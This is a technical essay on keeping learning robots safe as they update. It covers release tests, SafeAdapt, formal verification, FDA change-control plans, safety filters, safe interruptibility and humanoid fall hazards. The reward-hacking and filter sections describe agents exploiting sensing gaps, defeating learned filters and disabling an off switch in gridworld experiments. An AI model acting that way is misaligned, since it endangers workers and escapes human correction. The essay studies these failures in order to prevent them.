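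Freezing the policy does not prevent drift in its inputs, and every batch restarts the count of failure-free hours. An update can also change more than the policy's parameters. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* discusses the scaling that converts a network's output into movement. Suppose the packing policy produces numbers from 0 to 1, and the controller multiplies them by the highest speed in the training data. If that speed is 1.0 m/s, limiting the output to 0.26 holds the arm to 0.26 m/s. If new data raise the highest speed to 1.5 m/s, the same limit allows 0.39 m/s. A speed limiter outside the policy, set in metres per second, would avoid this error.

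### Testing each release

A company can also refuse to install any version that fails a fixed set of tests. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a release gate with five thresholds, and a policy has to meet all of them:

- at least 92% of grasps succeed
- no collisions occur
- the arm drops no more than 3% of parts
- the average cycle takes no more than 1.1 times as long as the baseline
- the rate of missed grasps is no more than 1.2 times the baseline

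Such a gate is useful for catching a version that has clearly become worse, but it provides much less evidence about rare events. If a policy completes 1,000 test cycles without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3% per cycle, at 95% confidence. At 600 cycles an hour, that is almost two collisions an hour. A 3% drop rate at that speed would mean 18 dropped parts an hour, which may be acceptable for plastic bottles but not for 5 kg castings near someone's feet.

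Thresholds relative to a baseline can also loosen over time. If the company uses each new release as the baseline for the next, ten releases that each only just pass could raise the rate of missed grasps about sixfold. The company should compare every release with the original baseline instead.

A policy's average score can improve even as it loses a particular skill. Suppose the old packing policy passes 900 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 950, but the new one fails 20 tests that the old one passed. If all 20 involve a hand on the rim of a box, the new policy introduces a serious danger despite its better score. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends running the same set of tests on every version and repeating them after hardware changes to reveal such losses.

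Nguyen and colleagues would go further and reject any update that makes a protected safety skill worse, no matter how much it improves other skills. They know of no humanoid robot that enforces this rule. The rule is also hard to apply without exceptions, because a robot sometimes has to forget outdated information about its body or surroundings.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose testing each update in a simulator or learned model of the world before it reaches the robot. This test is only as accurate as the simulator or model. After a gripper change, the simulator may still represent the old gripper, so they would permit only small updates until the robot has collected enough experience with the new one.

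Release tests should run the updated policy together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, warns that an update can throw off a monitor's calibration or make a safety filter incompatible. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) includes among its criteria for industrial readiness that safety is verified after any retraining and that learning cannot bypass the safety logic.

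### Limiting how far an update can go

Instead of testing each new policy afterwards, a company could restrict learning to policies that it has already proved safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region around a model's present parameters in which every model meets a given specification. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning:

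1. They list every state in which at least one action could lead straight to danger, along with the safe actions in that state.
2. They calculate how far each parameter can move from its present value while the policy still provably chooses a safe action in every listed state.
3. They let the agent learn a new task. After each update, they move any parameter that has left its permitted range back to the edge of that range.

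They tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The agent first learned one map, then a second with the holes in different places. The table shows the results after the second round of learning, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Dangerous states on the old map in which the agent still chose safely | Safe journeys on the old map | Success on the new map |
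|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Retraining with a penalty for changing important parameters | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary retraining made the agent's choices unsafe in only 12% of the dangerous states, yet 90% of its journeys ended in a hole. A few unsafe choices can matter a great deal if they occur on the agent's usual route.

The method is far from working on the packing arm. It needs a finite list of states and a rule that identifies every unsafe action. Six joint angles and six joint speeds, each divided into only ten levels, give a trillion combinations, without counting the camera image. Anisimov and colleagues also warn that the permitted region may become very restrictive for larger networks and may not contain a policy that performs the new task well.

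The proof has two other limitations that matter for an online learner. It assumes that the agent always takes the action it rates highest, so it does not cover exploration. It also covers only the dangers of the old task. If the company moves a box so that the arm can trap a hand against it, a policy can be unsafe even within the permitted region.

Anisimov and colleagues think SafeAdapt has an advantage over shields, which can hide the fact that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely. That is a reason to count how often a shield intervenes, but not to remove the shield. It can still protect the worker from such a policy, while SafeAdapt offers no protection outside the conditions of its proof.

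### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification aims to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. For a person detector, the requirement might be that it still finds the hand in a particular image if every pixel changes by up to 1%. A proof would cover an enormous number of images, but they would all be small variations of one picture, so it would not cover a hand in a different position or a new type of glove. To prove that the detector finds every hand, somebody would first have to define mathematically which images contain one.

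Tools for verifying neural networks are improving, and researchers compare them in an annual competition, in which thirteen tools took part in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Proving how a robot will move over time is harder, because each action affects the next input and the uncertainty accumulates. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) says such proofs are limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, and calls direct verification of motion planners with millions of neurons intractable. In its method, the large network proposes a movement and a small, verified controller carries it out. The proof then applies to the small component, as it does with a shield.

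Rounding is a further difficulty, because many verification methods treat numbers as exact, while a computer rounds the result of each calculation. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues found that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a requirement could be valid on one system and invalid on another. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's calculations and use them to mislead verifiers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An ordinary packing policy is unlikely to contain such a trap, but the result means that a proof about the ideal network does not necessarily hold for the program running on the arm.

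Verification still has a major advantage over running time when a policy keeps changing. Each update invalidates the proof, but a computer may be able to redo it before the next release. A weekly release schedule leaves no time for 3 million hours of testing, but it could leave enough to verify a small network against a precise requirement.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same problem with software that manufacturers want to keep improving. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The FDA can authorise the planned modifications as part of that application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* says the manufacturer does not need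 a new application for each covered change. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

A similar plan for the packing arm might allow retraining for new box sizes, as long as the gripper, payload limit, speed limit and working area stay the same and each version passes the original tests. A new gripper would require a fresh assessment. The plan would save a lot of repeated work on predictable changes. But the company has to describe the changes before they happen, and an online learner may change in ways nobody anticipated.

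ISO is also preparing ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply the risk management standard for medical devices to machine learning. The draft covers devices that need retraining and devices that learn continuously from patient data, without changing that standard's requirements. It reached the final approval stage in February 2026. Medical guidance therefore treats continuous learning as a risk to control, while the table in TR 5469 permits it only where it cannot affect a safety function.

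ISO 10218 has no clause on machine learning, so it gives robot companies no comparable procedure. They would also have to divide the responsibility differently. A software supplier might send the same update to 500 packing benches, each with a different layout that its integrator has assessed. The supplier can test whether the policy still packs well, but not whether the arm's new path could trap a hand at each bench.

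UN Regulation 156 already governs how carmakers manage software updates. A second survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) suggests it as a precedent for robots, while noting that it does not automatically apply to them. The survey recommends checking where an update came from and whether it suits the hardware, testing the affected safety functions, and releasing the update in stages with a way to restore the old version. A staged release limits how many workers a bad update can affect, but the first group still works beside an arm that has little operating history with the new software.

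The amount of work per update depends largely on how the integrator has designed the application. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that a component may need only a local check if an update preserves what the rest of the system relies on. For the packing policy, that means limits such as a 5 kg payload, a maximum speed and a fixed working area. If the gripper and the safety controller enforce those limits, the integrator can check after each update that they are still in place. But every update could invalidate the whole assessment if the limits exist only because the policy has learned to respect them.

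## Agents that learn from the limits placed on them

Each time the scanner stops the packing arm, the arm loses time and earns less reward. An agent that learns from reward therefore also learns from its stops and speed limits, even though nobody designed them as training signals. The standards treat a safety function as something that acts on the robot from outside, but it also helps shape the behaviour of a policy that learns online or was trained with the safety functions switched on.

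Functional safety attributes failures either to components that break at random or to design mistakes. A badly chosen reward is arguably a design mistake too, but unlike an ordinary one, such as a wrong payload setting, it can lead a learning agent to create the conditions for harm more often. If a gap in the protection lets the arm pack faster, training will favour behaviour that exploits the gap.

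### What a stop costs

Suppose the arm takes 6 s per part if it crosses the worker's side of the bench and 6.5 s if it goes around. On the short path, the scanner sometimes stops the arm, and each stop adds 2 s. If a share p of the cycles includes a stop, the short path takes 6 + 2p seconds on average, which is faster as long as p is below 25%. At p = 20%, the arm completes about 560 cycles an hour and stops about 110 times. An engineer who saw the arm stop that often would probably move the path, but the reward depends only on parts and seconds, so training keeps the arm on the short path.

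The company could make each stop longer, for example by requiring the worker to press a reset button. If each stop delays the arm by 30 s, the short path saves time on average only when fewer than 1.7% of cycles include a stop, and the arm will learn to stop much less often. However, the agent now also gains more from anything else that prevents a stop, including a failure to detect the worker.

### Working at the limit

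A reward that subtracts points for every second pushes a learned policy towards the arm's speed limit. If that limit is 0.26 m/s, an engineer might still program 0.20 m/s because the parts are easier to place at that speed. By the ISO formula, the arm would hit a clamped hand with about 212 N at the programmed speed and 276 N at the limit, both under the 280 N allowed. If real forces are 10% higher, they reach 233 N at the programmed speed and 303 N at the limit. With a learned policy, the integrator has to build a margin into the speed limit itself, because the arm may spend most of its time there.

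TR 5469 warns that if simple limits on the output are too tight, the learned component may mimic the limiter, which removes the benefit of using machine learning. Suppose the packing policy commands 1.0 m/s everywhere and the limiter always cuts the arm's speed to 0.26 m/s. The policy would earn the same reward by commanding 0.26 m/s itself, so it can't learn from experience to slow down.

That policy appears to behave safely until somebody raises the limit or the limiter fails. The arm would then move at 1.0 m/s, with about 15 times the energy. TR 5469 recommends limits that restrict safe behaviour as little as possible, which also gives the agent more chances to learn when to slow down. But the integrator may be unable to loosen a speed limit that protects a hand from injury.

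### When the reward or the sensing is wrong

*Reward hacking* means finding a way to score well without doing what the designer intended. TR 5469 describes such a solution as mathematically better but dangerous if it violates the assumptions behind the real task. It gives the example of a camera that follows people around to keep detecting them. A packing policy might learn to leave parts where the counting camera registers them as packed, even though the box will not close.

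An error in the safety system's sensing can have the same effect. If a learned detector misses the worker in certain situations, the arm does not slow down in them, so those cycles earn more reward. Because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, an online learner may come to favour those situations without any intention to deceive. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

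TR 5469 suggests two countermeasures. An independent system can verify the reward the agent appears to have earned and learn to counter the agent's tricks. Alternatively, developers can train the reward function in advance, using only the desired outcome. An independent check is easy to arrange for packing, since a scale can weigh each finished box. But if the checker also keeps learning, the company has two changing systems to assess.

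Neither countermeasure fixes a detector that misses people. A certified scanner works better because it reacts to any object that is large enough, which leaves far fewer gaps that a policy could learn to exploit. Freezing the policy stops it from drifting further towards a gap, but if it trained with the same faulty detector, it keeps what it has already learned.

### How often the monitor has to act

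Even without reward hacking, an agent that keeps triggering its monitor will test it far more often than a conventional program would. Suppose the monitor mishandles only one in a million of the situations that trigger it. The table shows how often the arm would encounter such a situation if it ran 2,000 hours a year.

| Triggerings per hour | Triggerings per year | Expected uncovered situations |
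|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24,000 | one in about 42 years |
| 120 | 240,000 | one in about 4 years |
| 1,000 | 2 million | two a year |

A speed limiter can easily intervene every few seconds, or about 1,000 times an hour, although an arm that came to a full stop that often could do little packing. Not every uncovered situation injures somebody, but two a year is 0.001 per working hour, 1,000 times the upper limit for performance level d. Even at 12 interventions an hour, the rate would be 12 times that limit.

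A processor that fails dangerously once in 10 million hours does so at roughly the same rate whatever actions the policy proposes. Some hardware, such as contactors, wears out with use, but the integrator can replace it on schedule. Replacing a monitor with an identical one, however, does not cover a situation that the original missed.

The figure of one in a million is also much less stable than a hardware failure rate, because it measures how common the uncovered situation was in one set of tests. TR 5469 notes that such error statistics assume the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in use. An online learner can break that assumption by changing how the arm moves, and so which situations it meets. If uncovered situations rose to one in 100,000 triggerings because they saved time, the arm would meet 20 a year instead of two.

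TR 5469 suggests including rare events with severe consequences in the data in proportion to their risk rather than to how often they occur. This helps with dangers that somebody has thought of. Engineers could look for others by searching, as training might, for situations in which the monitor fails, instead of sampling ordinary packing cycles.

### Learning with a filter switched on

When a shield or another *safety filter* corrects an agent's proposed action during training, designers must decide whether the agent should learn from the proposed action or the corrected one. Suppose the packing policy proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.26 m/s, and the arm places the part. Designers can record the success under either speed.

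Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that when a safety filter corrects an agent's action, the learning method determines whether to record the proposed action or the corrected one. On-policy methods learn from the current policy's own choices, so they have to record the proposed action, and the agent experiences the filter as part of its environment. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions that something else chose, so they can record the corrected action and treat the filter as an expert to imitate.

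The corrected action is not always close to the one the agent proposed. In the simulator built by Thumm, Trost and Althoff, if an action would drive the arm into a fixed object, the software draws random actions until it finds a safe one. Recording the proposed action would then attribute the result of a random movement to the agent's proposal.

Recording the proposed action also means the agent can learn that dangerous proposals are harmless, since the filter always corrects them. To discourage this, developers can subtract a penalty for each correction:

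r′ = r − α‖u_proposed − u_corrected‖²

where u is the action and α sets the size of the penalty. A large correction costs more than a small one. The penalty applies before anything dangerous has happened, unlike a penalty for collisions.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained agents to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight within 5 s. They set the permitted space 5% smaller than the figure, so an agent could follow the path perfectly only by breaking the limits. Agents without a safety filter broke the limits in 67% to 83% of training steps. The rate was about 0.2% for agents that had a filter, started from safe positions and were penalised when the filter corrected their actions. The remaining violations occurred because the team had softened the limits to make the filter's calculations solvable.

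Training with the filter also made flight smoother. A policy trained without the filter may push against it repeatedly in flight, causing jerky motion called *chattering*. In tests on a real drone, policies trained with the filter scored up to 20% higher than one trained with neither the filter nor a penalty.

### What happens when the filter is gone

The same experiment shows how much a policy can come to depend on its filter. The table gives each policy's average score in the simulator, out of 250, with and without the filter.

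| Training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy could barely fly without the filter. A penalty of α = 10 preserved the average score, although the scores varied much more than before. But every version, including those with the largest penalties, broke the safety limits once the filter was off, so the team advises against removing it.

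In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) had more success teaching a policy to work without its filter. Their simulated agent had to cross a small area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained versions of it with a filter based on a control barrier function, a penalty for unsafe proposals, both, or neither, and tested each version in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
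|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no protection. It performed almost perfectly with the filter on, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in tests without the filter. Training with the penalty alone gave a success rate of 91.9%, and adding the filter during training raised it only to 92.7%.

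The team also trained a humanoid robot with both measures, and it walked round obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. They argue that noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on such a robot. Those constraints don't apply to a packing arm bolted to a bench, and a success rate of 92.7% is far too low to protect a worker.

Adding a filter only after training has the opposite problem. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots competed to reach the opposite end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots using the paper's own method, which trained them with a learned filter and kept it afterwards, won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90.0%.

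The team then added the same filter to four rival policies trained without it. The share of games without a violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, while win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points. The rival policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting their play. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, the filter cut one rival's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without improving its safety.

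A company should therefore train the packing policy with the protection that the arm will have at the bench. The policy could lose the filter's protection without anybody switching it off, for example if the company moves the policy to a bench with a different scanner field, or if a software update changes the braking rate that the filter assumes. Testing the policy in a simulator with the filter disabled would show how much the company relies on the filter.

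### Can an agent learn to ignore interruptions?

Another approach is to choose a learning method in which interruptions do not affect what the agent tries to do. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong worked out when this is possible. They describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The person wants the robot to keep fetching boxes, but the interruptions teach it to stay indoors.

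Whether the robot learns this lesson depends on how it updates its estimates. Many methods store a value Q(s, a), the total future reward they expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, *Q-learning* moves this value towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum covers all actions available there. *Sarsa*, a similar method, moves it towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

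where a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next.

On a single trip outside, ignoring the discount γ, the robot can earn 1 point by carrying a box, but half the time the person forces it to shut down and it earns 0. Sorting indoors earns 0.6 points. Q-learning values being outside by the best available action, which earns 1 point, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the average of what actually happens, which is 0.5 points, so the robot chooses to sort indoors.

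Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not, but a small change fixes Sarsa. During an interruption, the modified version updates its values with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the person forced on it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time.

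The proof for Q-learning needs several assumptions:

- There are finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the agent's learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.
- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
- The interruption replaces the agent's action, and the agent records the replacement as the action taken.
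- An interruption command does not always work during learning, although its chance of working rises towards 100%.

The last assumption rules out using the proof for a protective stop. If a command always stopped the agent in a certain situation, the agent could never learn what the other actions there would achieve. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the agent's chance of ignoring a command after t steps can be 1/log t. At 50 steps a second, the packing arm takes 360 million steps in 2,000 hours, and it would still ignore about 5% of commands after that. Other permitted schedules give much lower figures, but never zero, and nobody would install a protective stop designed to ignore some commands.

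Another difficulty is that robots commonly learn with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible. The drone, the navigating agent and the competing robots all learned with methods of this kind. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all such methods can be made safely interruptible.

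*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the difference to whether a method is on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt show that this is not the deciding factor, because the corrected version of Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. The difference depends on the objective that the method pursues in the long run. A method that directly maximises the reward it actually receives will take interventions of any kind into account.

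Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, which then made many of its actions random. The two algorithms that ignored interventions left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. A packing arm that learned to ignore its stops might likewise fail to adapt to a worn joint that no longer moves as commanded.

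An agent that ignores interventions would keep proposing the movements that trigger the stops, which increases the demand on the monitor. A penalty for corrections reduces that demand by making the agent take interventions into account, but it also gives the agent a reason to prevent them. For the packing arm, the penalty is better if the agent can avoid corrections only by moving more safely. If it can also avoid them by exploiting a sensing error, a method that ignores interventions has an advantage.

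### Do sound limits make this irrelevant?

A strong reply to all of these concerns is that sound limits hold whatever the agent proposes, so what the agent has learned about them should not matter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which corrects every action that could eventually lead to failure and leaves all other actions alone. An agent behind such a filter stays safe throughout training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. The best policy it can learn with the filter also performs as well as the best policy that is safe without one.

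The proof assumes that training starts from a safe state, that a perfect filter exists and does not change, and that the world responds to actions the same way throughout. Worn brakes would violate the last assumption. A worker who changes habits in response to the arm might also violate it, unless the filter already allows for every movement the worker could make.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. One allowed an action only if the car could still stop afterwards. With this filter, the car committed no violations in any of five training runs on either of two tasks. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. It reduced violations compared with unfiltered training but did not eliminate them. With either filter, the car learned to perform at least as well as it did without one.

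The reply is therefore right about limits that are sound. A gripper that cannot lift more than 5 kg will not lift two parts that together weigh more, and training cannot find a way around that limit, however many attempts the agent makes or however much reward it could earn. The reply is much weaker for a camera network or a risk assessment that may have missed something, because "sound" then means only that nobody has found a gap yet.

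Wu and colleagues offer one way to look for such gaps. They trained their filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, which is a harder test than ordinary play. The filtered robots still broke a rule in about one game in ten. An integrator could test a monitor in a similar way before the arm starts work, and then record how often the monitor intervenes. If the count rises sharply, the integrator should find out why, even if every intervention has worked. The integrator should also investigate a falling count, because the arm may have learned to keep its distance or the monitor may have stopped detecting the worker.

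## Legged robots and software agents that have no simple safe stop

The packing arm's protections depend on two assumptions. The first is that a stationary arm is safe, so any protection can end in a stop. The second is that harm can be measured in physical units, such as newtons or joules, so engineers can set a limit below the harmful level. Both assumptions are reasonable for an arm bolted to a bench, but the first fails for a two-legged robot, and both fail for an agent that acts through software.

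### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

If the safety controller cuts the power to the packing arm, springs close the brakes and the arm stays where it is. Locking the joints of a humanoid robot holds its posture but doesn't keep it balanced. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the findings of an IEEE study group, notes that a humanoid may topple even with every joint braked and powered off, the usual safe state for a fixed arm.

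The humanoids in the study group's database average 163 cm and 66 kg. If such a robot fell like a rigid pole, it would release about 530 J, roughly a thousand times the energy of the packing arm at 0.26 m/s, and its head would hit the floor at nearly 7 m/s. From a lean of 5°, the fall would take about 1.2 s. These figures are rough because a real robot bends at the knees and hips, but no plausible correction would reduce the energy to that of contact with a cobot.

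Agility Robotics, an American company, met this problem while developing its humanoid, Digit. The company recalls in *Built for the Real World* that Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell whenever the two had trouble communicating. A cut cable stops the packing arm safely, but a lost connection on Digit created a danger that nobody had accounted for.

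Agility then put a safety controller inside its robot Digit to intervene if the main control system makes an error. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

### Balance becomes part of the safety function

A legged robot has to stay upright while it comes to a halt. The packing arm's protective stop works without the task program, but a humanoid may need to take another step before it can stand still. To do that, it has to sense its posture, predict where it is falling and plan where to put its foot. Prather and Keller conclude that these balancing actions are part of the safety system.

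If a humanoid balances with a learned policy, as the one trained by Yang and colleagues did, every stop depends on a neural network. This removes much of the separation that protects a worker from an untrustworthy controller. Under TR 5469, the network would arguably be at level A1, where it has to stay frozen.

Performance levels are also a poor fit, because they are based on dangerous failures per hour, and a humanoid can fall on a wet floor with every component working properly. Prather and Keller argue that a success rate describes such behaviour better. If a humanoid has to stop 12 times an hour and 99.9% of its stops succeed, it will fall about once every 83 hours. The limit for performance level d would allow no more than one failed stop in 12 million. The study group recommends learning from the car industry's ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good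 enough for the situation.

The group also sketches a scale for how a robot might respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to everything at once |
| 1 | Apply brakes to take energy out of the motion |
| 2 | Curl up to endanger a smaller area, wherever people happen to be |
| 3 | Observe the surroundings, then plan and carry out the safest way to reach a safe state |
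| 4 | Work at all times in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

The packing arm needs only the first two levels. Level 3 demands the most from the robot's software just when something has gone wrong, and it needs reserve power if the main supply fails. Level 4 avoids these demands by doing the work beforehand, much as a safety shield lets an arm move only while it still has a verified way to stop. But a robot can't always lean away from people. If one worker is in front of it and another is behind, it may have no safe direction to fall.

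### How much room a falling robot needs

As an example of a possible separation rule, Prather and Keller describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its direction of movement. For the average humanoid, that radius is 1.63 m. But a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.9 m during a 1.2 s fall. Keeping that person clear would take about 3.6 m before any allowance for sensing errors or the robot's own walking, whereas the packing arm needs 1.09 m.

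Separation monitoring protects people from the packing arm by stopping it in time, but no stop command can halt a legged robot's fall, so people must already be far enough away when the fall begins. The study group therefore suggests that when somebody approaches, the robot could stand almost still with both feet on the ground, in a posture from which it would fall away from the person.

Force limits carry over even less well. ISO designed its body-region limits for single robot arms, and according to Prather and Keller, nobody yet knows what limits would suit contact with a humanoid. They also warn against treating the existing limits as generic. Those limits are meant for tasks in which a person and a robot deliberately share a space, and a bystander in an aisle has not agreed to such a task.

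### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for legged and other balancing robots. The proposal for it lists the gaps in existing standards. ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers robot arms but not the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

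ISO's new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will apply to industrial mobile robots with *actively controlled stability*, meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms. The standard leaves out robots that an operator steers the whole time and robots that people ride or wear. It also applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid in a shop or a home would need a different standard.

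ISO had a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's *Robotics — Part 1*. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which national experts were reviewing and which could still change a good deal. DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the text as a European standard. Part 1 covers only the robot, and Part 2 will cover integration. If Part 1 is published first, an integrator who puts a humanoid at a packing bench will have requirements for the robot but not for the application.

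The IEEE group lists more gaps. Standards have no shared definition of stability, no agreed way to measure how close a robot is to falling, no thresholds for how stable it must be near people, and no test methods for checking that a balance function works. The American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, does not exclude legged machines, but it treats instability as the result of a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

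Prather and Keller propose tests in which a robot would stand still while somebody pushes it, walk over uneven ground, carry loads, hand objects to a person and recover from a fall. They acknowledge that a robot can meet far more combinations of task, floor and disturbance than anyone can test, and that nobody has shown that a robot that passes will do equally well at work.

### Barriers, and the first attempts to remove them

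For now, people are protected from legged robots mainly by fences, which collaborative robots were supposed to make unnecessary. Agility has put physical barriers around every humanoid it has deployed, and McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes these barriers as about waist high. They work, but they remove much of the benefit of a machine that can walk anywhere a person can.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot it intends to use without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) explains that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that it can also move out of the way, and that its response depends on the kind of human presence it detects.

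Sitting down is a sensible response for a legged robot that has no safe state, because a seated robot has less far to fall. But if the robot needed 2 s to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m in that time. The robot would have to detect them from well beyond that distance, which would be a problem at blind corners.

The detection also relies on AI algorithms, so a learned model determines when the robot starts to enter its safe state. Agility Robotics acknowledges that this requires new kinds of evidence. It wants developers to measure how often such models fail, identify why, and keep monitoring them in use for drift and unfamiliar conditions.

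Operating hours provide little of that evidence so far. According to Claims Journal, Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if none of those hours had included a dangerous failure, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of such failures is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range of performance level a. The earlier models also worked behind barriers, so the hours include little operation near people. Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, says in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that a machine can be clever on average without being safe in the worst case.

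Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots. Under ISO 12100, designers should remove a hazard before trying to guard against it, so an integrator should first ask whether the job needs legs. Packing boxes on a flat factory floor doesn't, and a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power would restore the simple safe stop.

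### Cooling plant that has to keep running

Industrial plants pose a similar problem, though without the risk of falling. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. Automation teams therefore have to define approved exit states, which are conditions the plant may safely end up in after somebody withdraws a controller's permission to act.

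Data centre cooling cannot be made safe by simply switching it off. Suppose a hall of 1,000 m² with a 4 m ceiling contains servers that give off 1 MW of heat. If the cooling stopped, that heat could warm the air by 10 °C in under a minute, although the racks and walls would absorb some of it and slow the rise. The cooling plant therefore has to keep running under some other controller when the software agent is stopped.

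Google's data centres were an early test of learned control. In 2016 Evans and Gao reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to that amount. Human operators still decided whether to follow them. Two years later, Gamble and Gao described a system that acted by itself in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. It worked in a cycle of five minutes:

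1. The system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud.
2. The networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions if it had low confidence in them.
3. It checked the best remaining action against safety constraints that the data centre's operators had set.
4. The local control system checked the instruction again, against its own constraints, before carrying it out.

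Operators could take over at any time, which returned the plant to its previous rules. The system also handed over control automatically if it violated a constraint, and it made the change gradually to avoid a jolt to the equipment. Energy savings rose from about 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than the plant could have tolerated, giving up some possible energy savings for safety.

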